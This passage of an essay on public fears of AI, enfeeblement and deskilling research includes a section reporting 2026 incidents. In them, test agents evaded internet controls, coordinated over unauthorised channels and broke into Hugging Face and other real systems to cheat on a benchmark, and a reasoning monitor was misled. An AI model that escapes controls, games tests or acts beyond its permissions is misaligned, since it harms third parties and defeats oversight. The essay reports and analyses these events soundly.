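Hou and colleagues compared readers' answers before and after the danger articles using a Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are if opinion changed than if it did not. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing, so both changes are very unlikely to be chance. A fall of 0.40 is a tenth of the scale's range. Readers were randomly assigned to packets, so the neutral readers serve as a rough control group, and their ratings rose slightly. Relative to that group's ratings, the danger articles lowered opinion of AI by about half a point.

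In the last row of the table, people seem less worried about losing control after reading about catastrophe, probably because the questions changed. Before reading, people rated mild statements, such as that humans may come to rely too much on AI. Afterwards they rated stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among people who had read about danger. This may mean that they became more worried about control, but the researchers compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones and found the result inconclusive.

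So an explicit, factual warning can shift opinion in under an hour, at least for a while. The experiment included no films and no follow-up weeks later, so it is not evidence about *The Terminator*. Its results do suggest that editors are unlikely to calm readers much by changing "the AI decided" to "the system produced", because readers respond much more to what an article says has happened than to its choice of verbs.

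Experiments with actual stories are rarer, and they have found effects other than fear. The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors showed people either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film. Those who saw the robot film understood more clearly what humanoid robots are, and people with a clearer understanding also felt a stronger connection between such robots and themselves.

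*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three more experiments. People who read or watched dystopian fiction, not specifically about AI, were more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Their trust in politics and their sense that they could influence it did not fall, contrary to the usual complaint about gloomy stories. This finding would need testing before anyone applied it to AI, and *Terminator 2*, whose heroes break into a company and blow up its research, would be an obvious film to try.

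### Sixty students in Budapest

These experiments measured opinions with fixed questions, so they can't show what people are able to imagine. The fullest evidence on that comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), for which Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. They excluded STEM students and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

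Each interview lasted 30 minutes to an hour. Students first said what came to mind when they thought about AI and robots. They then imagined one very bad and one very good distant future, without considering whether either was likely. In a separate part, they said what they expected to happen. This let the researchers compare what each student could imagine with what that student believed.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight of the 60 said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight were among the fifty who had brought it up. One young man said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Others knew the takeover plot from friends or internet jokes.

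Students easily described bad futures, with cities in flames, people fleeing from robots, and small bands of survivors under a machine dictatorship. For many, the first image came from *The Terminator*. About a third of the sample gave a title instead of a description. One student, asked about a bad future, answered "Like the Matrix!" and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. Films were also a source of quieter fears, including at least one about enfeeblement. One student mentioned *WALL-E* when she described a world in which AI does everything and people sit at home feeling useless.

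Students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short. They hoped for better healthcare, better schools and more security, often without giving details. The details they did give tended to be domestic, such as a house that obeys spoken commands or a robot that cooks and washes the dishes. Only a few mentioned a film, such as *Star Wars*, *Elysium* or *Her*. Some students gave fuller descriptions, drawing on video games, news about AI, their own use of it, or the pleasant opening scenes of films before the trouble starts.

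More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to describe. A smaller group said the opposite, but Vicsek and Pinter suspect that some of them were expressing a wish. One explained that the good future was easier because he wanted it to happen.

Few students believed what they had described. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic, while nearly everyone else thought it contained some truth but exaggerated it. The students thought the worst scenarios were unlikely and usually placed them 100 to 200 years away. They found the mildly good futures, with robots helping around the house, much more achievable. These interviews suggest that frightening films don't simply make people expect frightening things.

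A few students found the films' portrayal of AI so one-sided that they ended up with a more favourable view of it, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. An interview sample of 60 can't show how common this reaction is. Vicsek and Pinter also share Kelsey Piper's worry that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film.

Students interviewed after ChatGPT's release drew less on films when they talked about AI. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI. Students in the first wave often assumed that a machine could never be truly creative, but few in the second did. Some students found the films more plausible after using a fluent chatbot, while others saw how exaggerated the films were. The two waves included different students, and news coverage of AI had also changed, so ChatGPT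 may not explain all of these differences.

### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter call the main pattern in the interviews the "AI futures imagination gap", meaning that people can imagine and describe bad futures with AI more easily than good ones because their culture supplies far more stories about the bad ones. They think the students were willing to imagine something better but had no plots to draw on. A student can retell a film's characters, turning point and ending even if she finds them silly, but "better healthcare" gives her no such story to retell.

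The good and bad futures differed in scale as well as detail. In the bad ones, machines had become conscious or superhuman and society had collapsed or changed beyond recognition, while in the good ones people lived much as they do now, with better appliances. Hardly anyone described different working lives, a different way of sharing wealth or a new kind of government. A voter comparing these futures does not have much of a choice to think about.

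The researchers expect this to do political harm, because people who can't picture a good arrangement will find it hard to argue for one, and companies may then decide for them. One student made almost the same point, complaining that without a goal people keep adapting to whatever technology comes next. Placing the danger in the distant future may also do harm, since people feel less need to act on a threat that seems remote. A student who thinks AI becomes dangerous in 2150, for example, has little reason to ask about the AI system her local hospital is buying this year.

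The interviews show clearly that these students found bad futures easier to describe. It is plausible that films are the reason, but the interviews don't establish this, although Vicsek and Pinter build that cause into their definition. Good futures might be hard to describe whatever people watch. One student said hopeful films are scarce because they lack drama, and that could explain the short answers too. If so, more hopeful films would help less than the researchers expect.

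A better test would compare people who know many detailed stories about good futures with similar people who don't. Researchers could start with fans of *Star Trek* or Banks's Culture novels, though these fans chose the stories themselves. An experimenter could also randomly assign some people to read such stories, then ask everyone to describe a good future.

Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge the limits of their sample. Its sixty students, all in Hungary's capital, do not represent the country or people elsewhere. They were young and educated, which may have made them less afraid of AI, and they had probably seen more dystopian stories than older people. They referred almost entirely to Western films, and none mentioned Hungarian science fiction. The researchers suggest that one way to fill the gap is backcasting, a planning method that starts with a desirable future and works backwards.

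### What people say they fear

A machine revolt is not the most common fear when people write down their own fears about AI. Moreira and colleagues recruited 330 Americans who matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. Before showing them anyone else's opinion, the researchers asked them to write what they feared from AI on a black card and what they hoped for on a white one. Two researchers then sorted the answers into themes.

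Lost jobs came up 144 times, more than twice as often as any other fear. Irresponsible use by criminals, companies and governments came up 66 times, and misinformation, mostly faked videos and voices, 55 times. The other two leading themes were mainly hopes for better medicine and for help with dull tasks. On average, people rated their hope very slightly higher than their fear on a scale from 0 to 10.

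Yet according to the paper's abstract, the public "fears AI getting out of control". That fear did come up, for example 15 times among the most fearful white participants, and some independent voters worried about AI gaining consciousness. But it was not one of the five leading themes, so the abstract gives a rather different idea of what worried these 330 people than their answers do.

German surveys give a rough check on how far knowing the Terminator leads people to expect a machine takeover. In October 2020, a year after the Allensbach figure came out, Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) reported that 20 per cent of a representative sample of 1,004 people believed machines would take over the world, while about a quarter thought AI would not work and would fail to meet expectations. If both surveys were accurate, more than half of Germans could name the Terminator but did not expect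 a machine takeover. One in five is still a lot of people, though the survey does not show where they got the idea.

Bitkom (2026) interviewed 1,003 people in Germany by telephone and found that 69 per cent saw AI more as an opportunity and 27 per cent more as a danger. Bitkom is the association of Germany's digital industry, so it has an interest in favourable results, and the two-way choice doesn't show how many people think AI is both. The difference between age groups is more informative. Among people aged 16 to 29, 81 per cent saw an opportunity, compared with 58 per cent of those aged 65 and over. If Vicsek and Pinter are right that young people have seen more dystopian stories, the most exposed group is also the least alarmed. Young people probably also use AI more, so this doesn't prove that the stories are harmless, but it is evidence against a simple link between seeing them and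 worrying about AI.

### Countries with friendlier robots

There is little good evidence that people who grow up with friendly fictional robots are less afraid of AI, though they should be if hostile ones make people afraid. The usual example is Japan, where children know Doraemon, the robot cat. But only 6 per cent of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed presented research on Japan, and about a tenth compared several countries.

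India shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret. Moreira and colleagues cite work by Kapania and colleagues, who found Indians more optimistic about AI than sceptical Westerners. Fiction might be part of the reason, but so might news coverage, since Piper and Pearman found that newspapers outside North America were much less negative about AI. People in a fast-growing economy may also have their own reasons to welcome new technology.

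Western science fiction has spread around the world, and audiences in Japan and other Asian countries know Hollywood films such as The Terminator, although Vicsek and Pinter note that some of these countries have more distinctive traditions of their own. Maynard's count of AI films also gave the contrast little support. Even a large difference in attitudes between Japan and the United States would not show that Doraemon had caused it.

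### How much of the fear comes from films

The films probably explain a small part of how afraid people are and a larger part of what they picture when they think about danger. Calling weapons "killer robots" didn't increase opposition to them, and neither did a reminder of the films, except among devoted fans. Most of the fears Americans wrote down were about jobs, crime and lies, which people can learn about from an employer or a faked video of a politician. Someone who has lost her translation work to a chatbot won't feel safer because newspapers stop printing pictures of the Terminator.

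Attitudes also vary a good deal with what the AI is used for. According to Biały and colleagues, people are more supportive when AI helps with medical diagnosis and more sceptical when it monitors them or replaces human judgement. A general fear of machines learned from films would not produce such a sensible pattern.

Studies may understate the films' influence for two reasons. First, the effect of gradual, lifelong exposure is very hard to test when almost everyone has had it. A researcher would need a control group of adults who had never come across the idea of a machine takeover, and the student influenced by a film he hadn't seen suggests that such people would be hard to find. Second, researchers have seldom asked about the kind of AI the films depict. Biały and colleagues were surprised to find artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of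 thinking, almost absent from the studies of public opinion. A film could strongly affect people's fear of such AI and hardly change their answers to a survey about AI at work or in hospitals.

It has also become harder to tell whether a fear of AI comes from films or the news. Bitkom published its latest figures in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Moreira and colleagues collected theirs well before that. A person who now says that AI might escape human control could be remembering Skynet or last summer's headlines. Hou and colleagues' experiment suggests that the headlines alone could be enough, since the articles that changed readers' opinions were all non-fiction.

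## Human enfeeblement, and whether it is likelier than a machine revolt

One of the main arguments against the Terminator story is that people should worry less about a machine revolt than about enfeeblement, because enfeeblement is more likely. Headlines about runaway agents have made this argument harder to make than it was when rogue AI existed only in films and thought experiments. Researchers have now measured some early forms of enfeeblement, but AI companies have also reported agents breaking into real computer systems.

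### How a person loses a skill

A bookkeeper might hand the job of matching her firm's bank statements against its invoices to an AI system that makes fewer mistakes than she does. At first she checks every line, but the lines are nearly always right, so after a few months she checks one page in ten. Two years later she is slow at the work and unsure of the rules for foreign payments. When the bank's total differs from the system's, she can't tell which is wrong, so she asks the system to find the error too. Each step was reasonable, but each made the next more tempting, because the less she practised, the harder it became to check the work herself.

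Her trainee has never matched a statement by hand, so he has no skill to lose, but he may never acquire one.

Both of them can also make the simpler mistake of accepting a wrong answer they could have caught. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it can happen on the first day, before any skill has faded. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats automation bias and the loss of unassisted skill as separate harms. Switching the system off would end the automation bias but not bring back a lost skill. Researchers have to test people without the machine to find out whether they have lost a skill.

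### From Forster to *Human Compatible*

E. M. Forster imagined the end of this process in *The Machine Stops*. His characters live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine brings them food, music and conversation at the press of a button. When the music develops a fault or the bathwater starts to smell, they complain for a while and then get used to it. Eventually the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, breaks too. By then nobody understands the whole system, and the people who depend on it die when it stops.

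The passengers in *WALL-E* are luckier because, as WTOP notes, life blooms again on Earth at the end of the film. How bad enfeeblement would be depends greatly on whether people could recover in this way.

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who worked on *Slaughterbots*, discussed both stories in *Human Compatible* (2019). Most of the book is about keeping powerful AI under human control, but Russell wrote that enfeeblement would remain a problem even if engineers succeeded. Every generation has had to teach the next how to run its civilisation, which Russell estimated has taken about a trillion person-years so far. Once machines can store the knowledge and do the work, people have much less practical reason to learn it. He doubted that engineers could solve this, since the machines would be doing what people had asked, and thought the remedy would have to be cultural.

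### How a society loses its leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on power than on skill. People can lose power while keeping their skills. For example, a translator may be as good as ever and still lose her income, and with it her bargaining power, because a machine does the work for less.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. They think this need is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

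Suppose the drivers of a city bus company go on strike. The buses stop, commuters complain, and the company is negotiating within days. If software drives the buses, the few remaining staff can walk out with no effect because the company no longer needs them, even if it isn't hostile to them.

A similar change could affect the whole economy. Pay for work makes up around 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending around 70 per cent. People can reliably buy coffee mainly because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. If AI does most of the work, income stops going mainly to workers. Unless governments then redistribute it on an unprecedented scale, businesses have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

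Governments have depended on people too, for taxes, administration and military service. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that links this dependence to the spread of public education and political rights, because states needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that destroyed its followers eventually ran out of people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without them.

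Competition drives the process. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and investors will prefer the rival. Companies that profit from replacing people can then spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to pass a law against the replacement. Firms may also stop training people for work they expect AI to take over, and students may stop studying for it, before AI can do it well enough. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. The shortage of trained people then makes AI more necessary, so the loss of skill adds to the loss of power.

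Human enfeeblement does not require an AI system to disobey anyone. In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but have little say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and leaves people unable to afford to live.

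Human enfeeblement does require people to put up with it, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that they would. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but all of them make the problem worse. Jedlička points out that societies also have loops that slow change, because people notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means and organise against it. A slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition is therefore unlikely. But Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

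Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They asked whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answered "Not necessarily", because the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Another difficulty for Jedlička is that people have often resisted unwelcome changes by striking, withholding taxes or voting, and AI would weaken these kinds of leverage. Resistance is much more likely to work while employers and governments still need people. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about a society where disempowerment is already well advanced.

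### Doctors who stopped using the software

Most of the argument about society is still theory, but researchers can test whether individuals lose skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. One type of growth, the adenoma, can turn into cancer, so the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality. AI software can help by drawing a box around anything suspicious on the screen.

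*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their Polish clinics started using it. The adenoma detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

That is a worrying drop, but nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients to the two periods, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed. Sánchez classes the result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from a design open to other explanations.

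The study also leaves open whether the loss lasts. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations during the same months, although *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, another review, cites evidence that detection fell "after discontinuing" it. The doctors may therefore have got into the habit of waiting for the box to appear rather than forgotten how to search.

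Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 5,013 colonoscopies carried out by thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without the AI software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a slightly different measure from the one in the Polish study.

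| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six more experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients. Some individual doctors got worse and others got better, with three of each in the experienced group. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss found in the Polish study may be temporary and disappear when doctors stop using the software.

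This is encouraging but not conclusive. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14, so the study could have missed a modest loss of skill. They were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden such a loss. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the software, and people who never relied on a tool have little reason to get worse without it. The Polish doctors may have relied on theirs more.

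There is fair evidence that doctors who regularly use AI can perform worse when they work without it, but no good evidence yet that the loss is permanent. Neither study followed doctors for ten or twenty years or looked at people who had trained with the software from the start.

### Students, programmers and chatbot users

People who never learn a skill because they rely on AI may be a bigger worry than skilled people who lose one. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, and the version with hints raised them by 127 per cent. In a later exam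 without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the version with hints did about as well as that group.

A small trial with adults had a similar result. In the Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they hadn't used before. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and those without it 67 per cent. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. Programmers who asked it to explain things tended to learn more than those who just had it write the code.

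Both trials provide better evidence of cause than the Polish study, because the researchers randomly assigned who got the AI. But they measure reduced learning rather than the loss of an established skill, and they cover a short period. A programmer who learned less in an hour could catch up the following week. The trials do show that people can feel productive, and even be productive, while learning less than they otherwise would, and that the effect on learning depends heavily on how the AI works and how people use it.

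*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a study of judgement rather than skill, based on about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI to search for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways they would not otherwise have chosen. An example of the last kind is a man who asks the chatbot what to say to his wife and sends her its answer word for word.

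About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, and about one in 6,000 had a severe potential to distort their actions. Such cases are rare, but with many millions of users they still involve a lot of people. Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably than others, which fits the idea that enfeeblement can be pleasant while it is happening. But the researchers judged this potential from the text alone and did not follow the users, so they can't tell how many actually lost confidence in their own judgement.

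### Calculators and new skills

People have always given up skills when a machine could take over, usually without much regret. Few adults can do long division quickly, and calculators have not ruined mathematics. A bookkeeper whose software matches invoices might use the time saved to work out which customers are about to stop paying, which is probably more useful to the firm. On this view, deskilling gives people time for other work, and researchers who test only the old skill will always find a loss because they don't measure that work.

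There is also good evidence that AI assistance benefits patients. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 participants. Doctors with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. In two randomised trials of colonoscopy, AI raised detection rates by roughly 9 and 14 percentage points. If the software is nearly always available, a patient may well be better off with a doctor who uses it, even if that doctor's skills without it have slipped a little.

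Kulveit and colleagues accept that earlier machines worked like this, but they think AI is different. A calculator does the arithmetic and leaves a person to decide which sums are worth doing. An AI system can increasingly do both, so a person who moves up to the harder part of the job may find that AI can already do that too. The only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found hints at this problem. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, which was not a significant difference, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92 per cent. The cases were written descriptions rather than real patients, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but the results might still lead a hospital manager to question how much the doctors contributed.

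The calculator example is a good reply to the claim that losing any skill is a disaster, but a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, because it depends on there always being a harder task for people to move on to.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Evidence about rogue AI has changed more quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The tests ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products, but OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around those controls, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's.

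The agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. Most already had the answer they needed but expected the marking to be stricter than it was, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without gaining a point. At least one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems without permission. It paused, and another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

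OpenAI's account has some independent support. Two staff members of METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated among themselves over several days. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the website Planned Obsolescence, called the hack a "major warning shot" and perhaps the last one. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot".

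Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been instructed to attack a fictional target and told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. Anthropic concluded at the time that this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation.

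In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that nothing was real, despite plenty of evidence otherwise. In the most serious case, researchers reran the model from points in the original record and changed what it could see. Clearer signs that the system was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

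These events fit the plain meaning of rogue AI, a system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, so rogue AI no longer exists only in films. *Fortune* used the word in its headline, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The incidents also support part of the theory behind the worry. In a real case of instrumental convergence, some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group later.

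But the events don't support the film's story. The investigators found agents trying to pass a test, not agents that hated or feared people, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. The agents were also under instructions to attack computers in these tests, with some of the usual safeguards off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but it is judging its own product, and its first judgement, in July, stood for less than two months. METR's planned investigation of the Anthropic incidents will therefore be better evidence than either of the company's judgements.

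### Comparing like with like

Enfeeblement and rogue AI both come in mild and extreme forms, and a fair comparison of their likelihood uses forms that are about equally bad. Comparing a mild form of enfeeblement with an extreme form of rogue AI makes enfeeblement look likelier. For example, a bookkeeper is more likely to forget the rules for foreign payments than AI is to exterminate humanity.

Mild forms of both enfeeblement and machine revolt have already happened. Students have learned less with a chatbot, and AI agents have broken into companies. Reduced learning is probably far more common, since it takes only an ordinary chatbot and homework, while the known break-ins all came from unusual tests. People who call enfeeblement more likely are almost certainly right about everyday harm.

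Neither of the extreme outcomes, a permanent loss of human influence or a takeover by AI, has ever happened, and surveys of experts don't help much in judging which is likelier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so these numbers are rough impressions rather than careful estimates. The questions also combine the two risks, since disempowerment could come from a sudden takeover or from decades of growing dependence.

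The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts worked on, covers loss of control and threats to human autonomy separately and doesn't rank one above the other. It describes early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. It also says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause it. The report came out in February 2026, five months before agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't contradict the report, which is concerned with cases where people have no clear way to regain control, because OpenAI did regain it. But it does make AI systems look closer to having the capabilities that the report said they lacked.

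More facts about the present may not settle the disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed over what would happen next and what would cause it, but seldom over current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but Koçak and colleagues note a similar conclusion from a project that brought opposing experts together for months.

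The two risks differ more clearly in speed than in probability. Enfeeblement takes years, so people have time to respond, but responding never seems urgent in any given week. Rogue agents can act within days. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it publicly.

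Whether enfeeblement can be reversed depends on how far it has gone. A doctor whose detection rate has slipped can practise, and the Norwegian results suggest that a few months with the software do little lasting damage. But a profession that stopped training people a generation ago would have nobody left to teach beginners. Kulveit and colleagues think humans' loss of influence over whole societies could become "effectively irreversible" and even end in extinction. Recovery from rogue AI also depends on how far it has gone. OpenAI could stop its agents and repair its systems, but people who had lost a conflict with a much more capable AI would not get to try again.

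Campaigners have good reason to say that enfeeblement is already happening in small ways and that public discussion of AI should take it seriously. Catastrophic enfeeblement might be more probable than a catastrophic loss of control to rogue AI, but nobody has the evidence to show that it is.

### How dependence makes a rogue system harder to stop

The two risks could also occur together. A port might use AI to schedule its ships and cranes. The system is supposed to keep the cranes moving, and it starts falsifying safety records because inspections slow them down. The port's managers find out and could switch it off, but the last person who could plan the schedule by hand retired six years ago, and several hundred of the containers hold food. They leave the system running while they investigate, not because it resisted being switched off but because the port can no longer manage without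 it.

It is already difficult to check AI without the help of AI. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for further incidents. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed because no human team could have read so many. An earlier, smaller search, which also relied on an AI agent, had missed the records containing the fourth incident.

AI monitors can also fail in the same way as the systems they watch. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have caught the original break-ins. They would have missed the most serious one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught it. An organisation with several kinds of check is much safer than one with a single AI monitor. But it still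 needs people who understand the work well enough to notice when all the monitors are wrong, and firms stop training those people if they expect AI to do the job.

A visible failure can also push in the other direction, as Jedlička's argument would predict. After the July incident, OpenAI delayed its main training runs, tightened its controls and put more computing power into monitoring. Enfeeblement is less likely to cause such alarm, because the work still gets done and may even improve. Employers would have to look for it deliberately. Sánchez recommends that hospitals measure clinicians' performance with and without AI. The port in the example could have done something similar by asking its planners to run the cranes by hand one day a month.

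## Whether fear of rogue AI draws attention from other risks

Employers are unlikely to notice that workers have lost skills unless they check, so guarding against enfeeblement requires attention. Many critics of the Terminator story think it diverts that attention. For example, a hospital board might have one hour a year to discuss AI. If the members spend it on whether the software could turn against its owners, they may never discuss whether the junior doctors can still read an X-ray without it.

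Fear of rogue AI draws attention from another risk if people give that risk less attention than they would without the fear. Public concern about lost skills, for example, could grow every year even if the fear is slowing its growth. Evidence that lost skills get little attention, or that this attention is growing, is therefore not enough to settle whether the fear has this effect.

### Where attention might run short

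Fear of rogue AI could draw attention from other risks in people's minds, in the news, in research budgets or in lawmaking, and the evidence would look different in each case. People who have just read about rogue AI would worry less about other harms than people who haven't. Newspapers would print fewer articles about those harms in months when they print more about rogue AI. Funders who take up the risk of rogue AI would give less to other research, and legislators would drop or delay bills about harms that AI is already causing.

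Fear of rogue AI most plausibly draws attention from other risks where space or time is fixed. A newspaper has one front page, and a parliamentary committee with six days of hearings can't call every witness. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that human attention is finite too, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. They worried more about attention being drawn from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics than from other harms from AI.

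Fear of rogue AI could instead make people more worried about other AI risks. Someone who learns that an AI agent broke into a company may become more suspicious of the AI system that screens her job applications. Even if people have a fixed amount of attention, the extra attention for rogue AI could come from football or tax reform rather than from other AI risks.

### The case that doomsday distracts

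In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people argue about risk in public. An existential risk is usually a threat of human extinction or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, identify two complaints in the editorial. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI, which benefits the companies that sell it. The second is that it lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion of how to regulate AI.

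*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around social, economic and environmental harms that researchers have already documented. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as cyber attacks and disinformation. A Lords committee added that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

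A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might distract from other risks because the wonderful stories in books about it make it very easy to talk about. But a risk that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one.

Bory and colleagues distinguish between "strong" and "weak" narratives about AI. *WHO and artificial intelligence* explains that strong narratives describe AI as having human-like faculties, superintelligence or consciousness, as threatening human existence, or as so powerful that people must act urgently. Weak narratives describe particular applications, such as a program that sorts hospital referrals. Both kinds appear in policy documents, but academic and public debate mostly repeats the strong ones, and critics say this hides the harm that existing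 systems do.

Enfeeblement fits awkwardly into this scheme because a doctor getting worse at finding polyps belongs in a weak narrative, while the permanent loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe belongs in a strong one. A newspaper that followed *Nature*'s advice and stopped covering existential risk would have more room to report on doctors losing skills, but it would also have to leave out the most serious form of enfeeblement.

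### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the best test of the claim about individual minds in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They recruited all participants through Prolific, the survey website that Hou and colleagues also used, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

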